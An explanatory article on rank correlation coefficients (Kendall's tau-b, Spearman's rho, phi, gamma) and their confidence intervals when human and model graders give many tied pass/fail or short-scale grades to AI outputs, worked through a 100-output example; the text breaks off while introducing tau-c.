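# Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau-b and Spearman's rho when many AI outputs receive the same grade

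## Paired grades, ties and calibrated intervals

Kendall's tau-b and Spearman's rho are rank correlation coefficients. Each takes two sets of grades for the same items and returns a number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that the two sets put the items in much the same order, a value near 0 means that the orders are largely unrelated, and a negative value means that one order tends to reverse the other. Charles Spearman published rho in 1904. Maurice Kendall published tau in 1938 and added the "b" version, which corrects for ties (items that share a grade), in 1945. Most of the theory behind the coefficients' error margins assumes measurements so fine that no two items tie. Evaluators of AI systems now apply both coefficients to pass/fail marks and short rating scales, where ties are normal.

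*Paired grades* are two grades given to the same output by different sources, usually to check an automatic grader. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes three kinds of grader: code that tests an output, human reviewers, and language models that follow a written rubric. Human experts are slow and expensive. A model grader is cheap but can be wrong, so the guide advises teams to compare it closely with human experts before relying on it. For that comparison, a human and a model grade the same outputs.

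*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, compared human ratings with scores from two small language models and found a Spearman coefficient of 0.303 for the better one, with a 95% interval from 0.194 to 0.405. Whether such an interval actually has 95% coverage depends on the method used to compute it and on how many outputs share a grade.

Paired grades also arise when one grader marks two models' answers to the same prompts. A high coefficient then means that the models tend to get their higher grades on the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the fact that the more strongly two models' scores are correlated across questions, the smaller the uncertainty in the difference between their average scores. Ties affect the calculation in the same way in both cases, so the example of a human and a model grader covers both.

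### A hundred outputs, graded twice

Suppose a human and a model each mark 100 outputs as pass or fail, with this result:

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Human fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The graders agree on 90 of 100 outputs. Kendall's coefficient is based on how each grader orders the two outputs in every pair, not directly on that agreement count. The 100 outputs make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

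A pair is *concordant* when both graders rank its two outputs in the same order, and *discordant* when they rank them in opposite orders. A *tie* occurs when one grader gives both outputs the same grade. A tie is therefore something that happens between two outputs within one grader's marks. Agreement between the graders about a single output is a different matter. As Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, stress, a pair with a tie from either grader counts as neither concordant nor discordant. The 4,950 pairs sort as follows:

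| Kind of pair | How it arises | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | one output that both pass, one that both fail | 80 × 10 = 800 | 16.2% |
| Discordant | one that only the human passes, one that only the model passes | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.5% |
| Tie from the human only | same human grade, different model grades | 80 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 450 | 9.1% |
| Tie from the model only | same model grade, different human grades | 80 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 450 | 9.1% |
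| Tie from both | two outputs from the same cell of the first table | 3,225 | 65.2% |

Only 825 pairs, one in six, carry any information about whether the graders order outputs alike. The human and the model each tie 450 + 3,225 = 3,675 pairs, or 74%. Most of these ties come from the 85 outputs that pass, which all tie with one another and so make 3,570 ties. The 15 failures add another 105 among themselves.

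### Why coarse scales and good models produce ties

The *tie rate* of a grader is the probability that two randomly drawn outputs receive the same grade from it. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2026), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, give the formula: square the share of outputs in each grade and add up the squares. With 85% passes and 15% failures that is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. (The 74.2% in the sample is slightly lower because no output can pair with itself.)

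The tie rate, which is the sum of the squared grade proportions, is lowest when a grader uses all K grades equally often, and it then equals 1/K. Pass/fail grading therefore ties at least half of all pairs, and a five-point scale ties at least a fifth, however careful the grader is. The tie rate rises as the grades concentrate on one value. With pass/fail grading, it is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.91 at 95%, and 0.98 at 99%.

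Better models therefore produce more ties. Anthropic's guide reports that language models went from 40% to above 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a pass/fail test of software repairs, and a rise from 40% to 80% increases the tie rate from 0.52 to 0.68. The guide also recommends keeping old tests as "regression" suites, which should pass nearly every time and so produce almost nothing but ties. Deutsch and colleagues saw the same mechanism in machine translation, where expert raters gave tied scores to as many as 53% of pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors.

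A finer scale reduces ties, but by less than it would if graders used all its grades equally. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three model graders score the same 15,406 responses in several formats. The tie rate was 0.50 to 0.58 for pass/fail, 0.24 to 0.30 on a five-point scale and 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the longest scale, the graders used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and most of their scores were multiples of five. A scale with seven to ten equally used grades would have about the same tie rate.

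Ratings also bunch at the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve models rate pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. They measured how often the preferred response scored strictly higher and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between these two rates is the share of ties, which ranged across graders from 42% to 69% on a five-point scale and from 23% to 48% on a ten-point scale.

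The share of tied pairs also depends on which outputs are paired. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5, grading from 0 to 100, used about 20 distinct values and tied 67% of pairs. Gondara and colleagues found ties in only 10–14% of pairs on the same nominal scale. The graders differed, but a more likely reason is that Landesberg compared responses to the same prompt, while Gondara and colleagues drew pairs from the whole pool. Three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, so two responses to the same prompt tended to get similar scores.

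Some model graders produce few ties. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared 21 automatic graders of research ideas. Graders limited to whole numbers often tied more than 40–60% of pairs exactly, while those that produced decimal scores tied far fewer, and the paper's own purpose-trained models tied around 1% or below. An evaluator who can get a continuous score from the model may avoid most ties in the model's grades, but the human's pass/fail marks will still contain ties.

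### From one sample to the next

The evaluator usually wants to know how the model grader will do in general on outputs like these hundred. Miller makes this explicit for test questions, treating them as random draws from a large, unseen population. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) does the same for paired labels, defining the true value as the one an infinite supply of human and machine labels would give.

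That true value is the *estimand*, the population quantity that a sample coefficient estimates. Suppose the four cells of the example hold 80%, 5%, 5% and 10% of outputs in the population. Two new outputs are then concordant with probability 2 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16 and discordant with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005. The difference, 0.155, is a simple estimand for the association between the graders. The sample estimate is (800 − 25) / 4,950 = 0.157, which is very close only because the sample happens to have the same proportions as the population.

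Another hundred outputs might contain 84 that both graders pass and 6 that both fail, with the other two cells unchanged. The concordant pairs then drop from 800 to 504, and the estimate falls to 0.097. Such a sample would not be rare, since about 12% of samples from this population contain six or fewer shared failures. If the evaluator repeatedly drew samples and computed the coefficient for each, the results would form the coefficient's *sampling distribution*. The standard deviation of that distribution is the *standard error*.

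Four outputs had a large effect on the result. The sample size is 100, the number of outputs. These outputs form 4,950 pairs, but each output appears in 99 of them, so the pairs are not independent, and a standard error that treated them as independent would be far too small.

The calculation treats those 100 outputs as independent draws. Real evaluations often break this assumption, for instance when several outputs answer the same prompt. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Ties complicate the intervals even when outputs are independent, so we assume independence until we treat dependence separately.

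### Intervals and their coverage

In practice there is only one sample, so the standard error has to be estimated with a formula. This is easy for an average. The human's pass rate of 0.85, for example, has an estimated standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 0.036. A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that expresses its uncertainty. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here gives 0.78 to 0.92. The formulas for rank correlations are harder, and the common ones were mostly derived for data without ties. Pohle and colleagues set out to provide the missing formulas, and could find no comprehensive treatment that covered discrete data.

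*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that a 95% confidence interval, once computed, either contains the true value or does not. The 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind the calculation hold. The absence of ties is often one of those assumptions, and coarse grades produce many ties.

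*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples whose interval contains the estimand. An interval is *calibrated* when its coverage is close to the stated level. Evaluators also use "calibrating" in a separate sense, to mean adjusting a model grader until it matches human experts. The interval for a grader's correlation with a human can be calibrated even when the grader is badly adjusted and the correlation is poor.

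If a model's outputs pass 95% of the time and 20 of them are graded, all twenty pass with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The estimated pass rate is then 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the "95% interval" is the single point 1, which misses the true value of 0.95. Samples with one to four failures give intervals that contain 0.95. Samples with five or more give intervals that miss it, but these samples are very rare. Overall coverage is therefore 64% instead of the nominal 95%.

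The same problem occurs at other sample sizes and true proportions. In Anglin's simulations of the same interval, coverage was often below 90% for samples under 50 when the true proportion was high, and sometimes fell to 60% or less. With 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage of 92.5%, which means the 95% interval missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, warned that this erratic behaviour is more persistent than statisticians had appreciated, and that textbook rules about when the interval is safe cannot be trusted.

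Coverage can also be too high. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. An interval from −1 to 1 would always contain a correlation coefficient but would give the evaluator no information about its value.

### Three questions about ties

Ties bear on three questions that are easy to run together.

If the human and the model each failed 15% of outputs independently at random, about two outputs in a hundred would fail with both, but the example has ten. A test of no association assesses whether chance alone could plausibly produce such an excess. It is valid if, when the two sources are unrelated, it falsely reports an association no more often than it should, say 5% of the time. This requires knowing only how much the coefficient varies in that case, and ties change that variation.

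Evaluators want to know how strongly a model grader's grades are associated with a human's, and how far the sample estimate may be from the true value. Few seriously doubt that there is some association. The interval should therefore reflect how much the coefficient varies between samples at the actual strength of association, which may be quite different from how much it varies under independence. For this reason, a valid test of independence is no evidence that an interval around a non-zero coefficient has its stated coverage.

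The coefficient may not measure what the evaluator wants to know. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes the general point about AI benchmarks that the same run can support scores with different estimands, and that an ordering under one need not hold under another. In the running example, an evaluator who plans to use the model to screen out bad outputs may care most that it caught 10 of the 15 outputs the human failed and rejected 5 that the human passed. Someone who wants to pick the best of several outputs has to choose among the 85 that the model passed, and its grades don't order those at all. Both could compute the same tau-b, with the same well-calibrated interval, and learn little about their decisions.

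## How the two coefficients correct for ties

The simple estimate of association computed for the hundred doubly graded outputs is Kendall's original coefficient, which statisticians now call *tau-a*. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n outputs, it is

tau-a = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2) = (800 − 25) / 4,950 = 0.157

That looks weak for two graders who agree on 90 of 100 outputs, and the denominator is the main reason. If the model had copied all of the human's grades, all 85 × 15 = 1,275 pairs of a pass with a fail would be concordant, but tau-a would still be only 0.258. *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data* (2018) warns that tau-a is likely to understate correlations in binary and ordinal data, where ties are common.

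### From tau-a to tau-b

*Tau-b* keeps the numerator and changes the denominator. Let H be the number of pairs to which the human gives two different grades, and M the number to which the model does. The new denominator is the geometric mean of the two, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) describes it:

tau-b = (C − D) / √(H × M)

In the example, H and M are both 1,275, so tau-b is 775 / 1,275 = 0.608. A model that copied the human's grades would now score exactly 1.

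There are two ways to find H. The first starts from the kinds of pair: the human separates the concordant pairs, the discordant pairs and the pairs that only the model ties, which makes 800 + 25 + 450 = 1,275. The second needs only the number of outputs at each grade. A group of t outputs with the same grade contains t(t − 1)/2 tied pairs, so

H = n(n − 1)/2 − Σ t(t − 1)/2 = 4,950 − 3,570 − 105 = 1,275

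where the sum runs over the human's grades. Rider (1952), in *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, gives this version, and the statistical package SAS also corrects for tied pairs when it computes tau-b, according to SAS's *Kendall's Tau-b Correlation Coefficient*.

Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026), in *smartcor*, write the denominator of tau-b as the square root of (C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂), where T₁ and T₂ "count tied pairs on each variable". This is correct only if T₁ and T₂ exclude the pairs that both graders tie. Entering all 3,675 of the human's ties and all 3,675 of the model's gives 0.172 instead of 0.608. When there are ties, the difference between the probabilities of concordance and discordance is tau-a, though Harshvardhan and Ranjan describe it as tau-b.

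The size of the correction depends on how many ties there are. Laurencelle (2022), in *Le tau de Kendall et deux variantes pour mesurer la cohérence*, works through two small data sets, both with a tau-a of 0.733. In the first, each source ties one of the 15 pairs, and tau-b is 11 / √(14 × 14) = 0.786. In the second, the sources tie 4 and 9 of the 45 pairs, and tau-b is 33 / √(41 × 36) = 0.859.

### Kendall's two kinds of observer

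Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, compared two existing treatments of ties, one by Student and one by Max Woodbury, and explained when each is better. Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain the difference in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*. Woodbury's treatment assumes a true order without ties and an observer who sometimes fails to tell two items apart. The observer should have ordered those items, so the pair stays in the denominator. Applied to Kendall's coefficient, this gives tau-a, which measures the observer's accuracy. Student's treatment assumes two observers and no known true order. A pair that an observer ties provides no information about how well the two orders agree, so it drops out of that observer's part of the denominator. This gives tau-b, which measures agreement.

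Woodbury's version is also the average coefficient over all the ways of breaking the ties. Urbano and Marrero give an example with six items in a known order, three of which an observer ties. The three tied items can be ordered in six ways, which give values of tau from 0.2 to 0.6. The mean of these values is 0.4, which equals tau-a.

A human who marks outputs pass or fail does not give a true order without ties, so comparing human and model grades is closer to Student's case. The fit is still imperfect, because both of Kendall's versions assume that a tie means only that the observer cannot see the difference between two objects. Kendall noted that the objects may instead be truly indistinguishable. If two outputs are in fact equally good, a grader who ranks one above the other has made an error, but neither tau-a nor tau-b counts the pair as discordant. Urbano and Marrero left that case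 to future work.

Some programs rank outputs by sorting them by grade and numbering them from 1 to n, which breaks every tie without telling the user. If the program breaks ties at random, separately for each grader, the result varies around tau-a. If it leaves tied outputs in file order, the result is worse, because all 3,225 pairs that both graders tie then count as concordant. In the running example, the coefficient would be about 0.81 if the file order were unrelated to the grades. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, rejects arbitrary tie-breaking for a similar reason. In the link data Vigna studied, 99.95% of English Wikipedia's pages had the same number of incoming links as some other page.

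### Spearman's rho from midranks

Spearman's coefficient is computed from ranks, so tied outputs need a shared rank. The usual choice is the *midrank*, the average of the ranks the group would occupy. In Rider's example, two objects tied for fourth and fifth place both get 4.5, and four objects tied for places two to five all get 3.5.

The 15 outputs the human failed occupy places 1 to 15, counting from the bottom, and get a midrank of 8. The 85 passes occupy places 16 to 100 and get a midrank of 58. Pohle and colleagues give an equivalent formula that doesn't require listing the places. An output's midrank is the middle rank, (n + 1)/2, plus a half for each output graded below it and minus a half for each one graded above it. A pass has 15 outputs below it and none above, so its midrank is 50.5 + 7.5 = 58.

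*Spearman's rho* is the ordinary Pearson correlation of the two sets of midranks. Passes lie 7.5 above the mean rank of 50.5 and failures lie 42.5 below it. The calculation needs three sums:

- The cross-product P multiplies each output's two deviations and adds up the results. The 80 shared passes contribute 80 × 7.5² = 4,500, the 10 shared failures 10 × 42.5² = 18,062.5, and the 10 disagreements −10 × 7.5 × 42.5 = −3,187.5. The total is 19,375.
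- The human's sum of squares A is 85 × 7.5² + 15 × 42.5² = 31,875.
- The model's sum of squares B is the same, because the model also passes 85 outputs.

Then rho = P / √(A × B) = 19,375 / 31,875 = 0.608.

Without ties, each sum of squares would be (n³ − n)/12, or 83,325 for a hundred outputs. *Uncorrected rho* divides P by that number even when there are ties, which gives 0.233 here. Uncorrected rho is to rho what tau-a is to tau-b, and it equals the average rho from breaking the ties at random. Pohle and colleagues divide by n³/12 instead, which makes no visible difference with a hundred outputs.

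### Why the textbook shortcut fails

Many textbooks give a quicker formula for Spearman's coefficient, in which d is the difference between an output's two ranks:

1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n)

As Harshvardhan and Ranjan note, the shortcut holds only when there are no tied ranks. Someone who applies it to midranks gets a plausible number with no warning that it is wrong. In the example, 90 outputs have the same midrank from both graders. The other ten have a midrank of 8 from one grader and 58 from the other, so each has a d² of 2,500 and the sum is 25,000. The shortcut gives 1 − 150,000 / 999,900 = 0.850, although rho is 0.608.

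A little algebra shows where the excess comes from. The sum of squared differences is always A + B − 2P. Writing N for the untied value (n³ − n)/12, the shortcut becomes

1 − (A + B − 2P) / 2N = P/N + [1 − (A + B) / 2N]

The first term is uncorrected rho. The bracketed term is the average proportion by which ties reduce the two sums of squares. It is zero without ties, and with ties it raises the shortcut value regardless of how the graders' marks are related. In the example it is 0.617, which gives a shortcut value of 0.233 + 0.617 = 0.850. Two graders who each failed 15 outputs independently and at random would have a true rho of zero but a shortcut value of about 0.62.

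The error is smaller when there are few ties, so a check on fine-grained scores will not reveal it. Library functions usually avoid the problem. R's standard correlation function returns tau-b when the user selects Kendall, according to *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*. It returns tie-corrected rho when the user selects Spearman, according to *Loss Data Analytics* (2018). The risk is in spreadsheets and code written from the textbook formula.

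### The common form of the two corrections

Tau-b and rho correct for ties in the same way. Both give every pair of outputs two scores, one from the human's grades and one from the model's, then multiply the two scores and add up the products over all pairs. They divide this total by the geometric mean of the two totals that result from comparing each grader with itself.

For tau-b, a grader's score for a pair of outputs is the sign of the difference between their grades: +1, −1, or 0 for a tie. The products of the two graders' scores sum to C − D, and the human's squared scores sum to H, the number of pairs the human separates. Tau-b is therefore the correlation between the two graders' signs. For rho, the score is the difference between the outputs' midranks, and the same calculation gives the Pearson correlation of midranks. Vigna traces this form to Kendall's 1945 paper, which built on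 an observation by Henry Daniels, and points out that it is formally identical to cosine similarity. The square root of the sum of a grader's squared scores measures what Vigna calls "untieness". It is zero when all of the grader's grades are equal, and the coefficient is then undefined.

Pohle and colleagues write the population versions in the same form, with self-scores that depend only on tie probabilities. For tau-b, the self-score is the probability that a grader gives two randomly drawn outputs different grades, which is 1 minus the tie rate (also called the two-way tie probability). In the example's population, tau-b is 0.155 / (1 − 0.745) = 0.608.

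For rho, the self-score depends on a *three-way tie*, in which three randomly drawn outputs all receive the same grade. Its probability is the sum of the cubed grade proportions, here 0.85³ + 0.15³ = 0.6175. Three outputs come in because a midrank compares an output with all the others. Pohle and colleagues show that uncorrected rho in the population is three times the average of a product of two signs: the human's comparison of a first output with a second, and the model's comparison of the first with a third. To get the human's self-score, let the human make both comparisons and consider the possible cases:

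- If all three grades differ, the product is +1 when the first output is the highest or the lowest, and −1 when it is in the middle. The average over the three positions is 1/3.
- If exactly two grades are equal, the product is +1 when the first output is the odd one out, and 0 otherwise. The average is again 1/3.
- If all three are equal, the product is 0.

The overall average is a third of the probability that the three are not all tied, so multiplying by three gives a self-score of 1 minus the three-way tie probability. In the example, the uncorrected population rho is 0.2325, and 0.2325 / (1 − 0.6175) is again 0.608.

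The two probabilities also show how large each correction is. The last two columns of this table give the factor by which each correction multiplies its coefficient when both graders use their grades in the stated proportions.

| Grades | Two-way tie | Three-way tie | Tau-a to tau-b | Uncorrected rho to rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five grades, equally used | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Pass/fail, 50% pass | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
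| Pass/fail, 85% pass | 0.745 | 0.6175 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Pass/fail, 95% pass | 0.905 | 0.8575 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

When grades are spread across a five-point scale, omitting the tie correction changes rho very little, but at a pass rate of 95%, the correction accounts for most of the value of both corrected coefficients.

### Pass/fail grades: one coefficient under three names

Tau-b and rho both came out at 0.608 because they are always equal when both graders mark pass or fail. Both then equal *phi*, the Pearson correlation of the grades coded as 0 and 1.

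To see this for tau-b, let a be the number of outputs that both graders pass, b the number that only the human passes, c the number that only the model passes, and d the number that both fail. Counting pairs as in the example gives C = ad and D = bc. The human separates (a + b)(c + d) pairs and the model (a + c)(b + d). Therefore

tau-b = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

which is the standard formula for phi, as Harshvardhan and Ranjan give it.

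For rho, suppose a grader fails f of the n outputs. The failures have the midrank (f + 1)/2 and the passes have (n + f + 1)/2. The gap is n/2 for any f, just as 58 − 8 = 50 in the example. Each midrank is therefore a constant plus n/2 times the 0/1 grade. Adding a constant to a variable, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged, so the correlation of the midranks equals the correlation of the grades. *Loss Data Analytics* derives the same result from the table counts.

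When both graders give only pass or fail, tau-b, Spearman's rho and phi are equal, so an evaluation needs to report only one of them. Machine-learning papers often call phi the Matthews correlation coefficient. If a program prints different confidence intervals for the three, the difference comes from the interval methods. Without the correction for ties, rho for two pass/fail graders is 1.5 times tau-a in the population, here 0.2325 compared with 0.155.

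Often the human grades pass/fail while the model uses a finer scale. Rho then equals tau-b times a factor that does not depend on how well the graders agree. Because the human has just two midranks, the numerator of rho depends only on the total of the model's midranks over the outputs that the human passed. Comparisons between two passed outputs cancel in that total, leaving a quantity proportional to C − D. In large samples the factor is √(1.5 × (1 − t₂) / (1 − t₃)), where t₂ and t₃ are the model's two-way and three-way tie probabilities. It is 1.12 if the model uses five grades equally, and 1.22 if its scores have no ties.

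### Where the coefficients part company

When both graders use three or more grades, tau-b and rho can respond differently to the same disagreement. Rider has two judges rank six objects with ties. Read as grades from lowest to highest, the rankings amount to a human on a three-point scale and a model on a five-point scale:

| Output | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's grade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
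| Model's grade | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Human's midrank | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model's midrank | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

Of the 15 pairs, ten are concordant and none is discordant. The human separates 11 pairs and the model 14, so tau-b is 10 / √(11 × 14) = 0.81. The midranks have a cross-product of 14 and sums of squares of 15 and 17, so rho is 14 / √(15 × 17) = 0.88. (The shortcut gives 0.886 here, which is close enough to pass unnoticed.)

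The gap arises because tau-b counts every concordant pair once, while rho gives more weight to pairs that are far apart. Outputs d and e differ by 3.5 midranks for the human and 5 for the model, so they contribute 3.5 × 5 = 17.5 to the sum over pairs. Outputs a and b contribute only 2 × 1.5 = 3. The five pairs with a tie are at most 2.5 midranks apart in the other grader's ranking, so they lower rho less than tau-b. With pass/fail grades, rho weights all concordant pairs equally, because every pair that a grader separates is exactly n/2 midranks apart.

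Such a gap can also occur without ties. In another of Rider's examples, two judges rank five objects without ties, and tau is 0.4 while rho is 0.6. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that a grader with a rho of 0.6 on one test follows human judgement more closely than a grader with a tau-b of 0.5 on another.

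## What the coefficients measure when grades are coarse

Even two values of the same coefficient can be hard to compare. Tau-b and rho measure how one set of recorded grades relates to another, and a pass or fail grade records only part of the judgement behind it. If two model graders judge quality equally well but one is more lenient, their coefficients against the same human grader will usually differ.

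### From judgements to grades

Suppose two graders each form an impression of an output's quality on a continuous scale and pass the output if the impression is above a threshold. There are then two associations, one between the impressions and one between the recorded grades. To see how they are related, let the two impressions follow a bivariate normal distribution with Pearson correlation r = 0.8.

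If each grader passes exactly half of the outputs, the thresholds are the medians. Two normal variables with correlation r fall on the same side of their medians with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 0.795 here. When both pass rates are one half, phi is the share of outputs on which the graders agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it is 0.795 − 0.205 = 0.59. In general,

phi = (2/π) arcsin r

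*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) gives the same expression for Kendall's tau between the two normal variables before they are cut into grades. The expressions match because, for any pair of outputs, the difference between the human's two impressions and the difference between the model's two impressions are also normal, centred on zero, with correlation r. The pair is concordant when both differences have the same sign, which is as likely as the human's and the model's impressions of a single output falling on the same side of their medians.

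A median cut therefore leaves tau-b equal to the uncut tau, but it lowers rho. Rho between the uncut impressions is (6/π) arcsin(r/2), or 0.79, and after the cut it is 0.59, the same as tau-b.

Now keep the impressions as they are, but let the human pass 85% of outputs and the model 95%. The human's threshold then lies 1.04 standard deviations below the mean, and the model's 1.64. Numerical integration puts 4.1% of outputs below both thresholds, and the pass rates determine the other three cells:

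| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 84.1% | 0.9% | 85% |
| Human fails | 10.9% | 4.1% | 15% |
| Total | 95% | 5% | 100% |

If the graders were independent, both would fail 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of outputs. Phi is the excess over that share, divided by the product of the standard deviations of the two grades:

phi = (0.0411 − 0.0075) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.43

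Phi also falls when the graders have equal pass rates, but by less. With r still at 0.8, phi is 0.54 if both graders pass 85% of outputs and 0.47 if both pass 95%.

In the unequal case, tau-b and rho both estimate a population value of 0.43. Pohle and colleagues prove that the sample coefficients converge to the population values for the recorded grades as the sample grows. With enough outputs, a calibrated 95% interval will therefore exclude both 0.59 and 0.8, and grading more outputs will only narrow it around 0.43. The interval is accurate for the association between the recorded grades but does not contain the association between the graders' judgements.

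Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, call the step from continuous to discrete values irreversible "whatever the sample size". They simulated 10,000 samples of 100 pairs from a distribution with an underlying tau of 0.5, then converted the two variables to small counts with means of 1 and 2. They used each coefficient to estimate the parameter that sets the strength of the underlying association, whose true value was 2. The original continuous data gave an average estimate of 2.04. The counts gave 1.26 from tau-a, 2.21 from tau-b and 4.36 from gamma, which correspond to underlying tau values of roughly 0.39, 0.53 and 0.69. Breaking the ties with random noise gave 1.27, no better than tau-a. Tau-b was slightly too high in this simulation and much too low in the normal example above, so there is no general rule for which way to adjust it.

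### A ceiling below 1

If r is 1, the human and the model order all outputs identically. With pass rates still at 85% and 95%, the model fails the worst 5% of outputs, all of which are among the 15% that the human fails. Phi is then (0.05 − 0.0075) / 0.0778 = 0.55, the highest value possible with these pass rates. The lowest is −0.10, which occurs when the graders never fail the same output.

Statisticians call this problem *non-attainability*. For continuous variables, many measures of association do not depend on each variable's own distribution. Neslehová (2007), in *On rank correlation measures for non-continuous random variables*, explains that this generally fails when the distributions have jumps, as grade distributions do. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) likewise notes that when counts include many zeros, rho's attainable range depends on the two distributions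 and is usually narrower than −1 to 1.

The tie corrections in tau-b and midrank rho raise the ceiling but do not remove it. As Genest and Neslehova state the condition, the two coefficients reach 1 or −1 only if one grade is a strictly monotone function of the other. Each human grade must then correspond to exactly one model grade, and two pass/fail graders can meet this condition for a coefficient of 1 only if their pass rates are equal. Otherwise, with p as the lower pass rate and q as the higher, the ceiling on phi is

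√(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

If a human grader passes 85% of outputs, the coefficients can be at most 0.79 for a model grader that passes 90%, 0.55 for one that passes 95%, and 0.24 for one that passes 99%.

Giving the model a finer scale does not help. Suppose the model produces continuous scores with no ties, ranked exactly in the order of the human's impressions, while the human still records an 85% pass rate. Every output the human passed then scores higher than every output the human failed. Yet tau-b is only √(1 − 0.745), or about 0.50, because the human ties 74.5% of pairs and the model ties none. Rho is 0.62.

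This matters most when an evaluator compares two model graders, or judges. Suppose a human passes 85% of outputs. Judge A also passes 85%, and its impressions correlate at 0.8 with the human's. Judge B passes 95% and orders outputs exactly as the human does. Phi is 0.54 for judge A and 0.55 for judge B, so the two look equally good, even though moving the threshold would make judge B agree with the human on every output and could not do so for judge A. The model grader in the running example, at 0.61, looks better than both. These are population values, so a larger sample would not separate the judges properly.

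Whether phi has misled the evaluator depends on how the grades will be used. If a pipeline will use the passes and fails as they stand, judge B's leniency is a defect, because out of every 100 outputs it catches only 5 of the 15 that the human fails, while judge A catches about 9. Judge A also rejects about 6 outputs that the human passes, and judge B rejects none. In this case phi at least measures association between the grades that will be used, although a single number cannot show how much each kind of error matters. If the evaluator can still move the threshold, or wants to know how well each judge can tell better outputs from worse ones, the underlying association matters more. In both cases, a coefficient from pass/fail grades means little without the two pass rates.

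Dividing phi by its ceiling gives judge B a perfect score but overcorrects for weaker judges. With r = 0.8, the rescaled value is 0.54 when both graders pass 85% and 0.79 when the model passes 95%, so the lenient judge now scores higher with the same skill. Warrens (2008) shows that this kind of rescaling turns a family of coefficients for two-by-two tables into a single one, Loevinger's H. The rescaled coefficient is therefore a different measure from phi, and it also depends on the pass rates.

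### Four other coefficients

Statisticians have proposed several measures that treat ties differently. The table below gives their values for the running example and for the same normal impressions (r = 0.8) cut at three pairs of pass rates. Each pair lists the human's rate first.

| | Running example | 50% and 50% | 85% and 85% | 85% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b, rho and phi | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
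| Gamma | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Tau-c | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Somers' D, human's grade as outcome | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Polychoric correlation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

**Gamma**, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, drops every tied pair from the denominator. In the running example it is (800 − 25) / (800 + 25) = 0.94. It measures how much more often the graders agree than disagree on the order of two outputs when neither grader ties them. Applying it to all pairs of outputs requires assuming that the graders would agree just as often on the tied pairs, five in six here, if they had to order them.

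Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma to tau-b because it has no ceiling below 1. But gamma reaches 1 very easily, because one concordant pair is enough if there are no discordant ones. Judge B, for example, has a gamma of 1 even though it passes two thirds of the outputs that the human fails. Gamma also discards most of the data, and its intervals need special care when one cell of the table is empty or nearly empty.

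Gamma has the advantage that, for pass/fail data, multiplying a whole row of the table by a constant leaves it unchanged, because it is a function of the odds ratio, ad/bc in the notation of the four cells. Tajar, Denuit and Lambert (2001), in *Copula-type representation for random couples with Bernoulli margins*, argue that a satisfactory measure for such data should not depend on the margins, which here are the two pass rates. If an evaluator deliberately includes twice as many human-failed outputs in the test set, phi rises from 0.61 to 0.65 in the running example, while gamma stays at 0.94. Gamma does change when a threshold moves, because outputs shift from one cell to another. In the table above, this takes gamma from 0.88 to 0.95 with no change in the underlying judgements, whose uncut gamma (the same as tau when nothing ties) is 0.59.

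**Tau-c**, due to Alan Stuart, corrects for the number of grades instead of the number of ties. With m as the number of grades on the shorter of the two scales,

tau-c = 2m(C − D) / (n²(m − 1))

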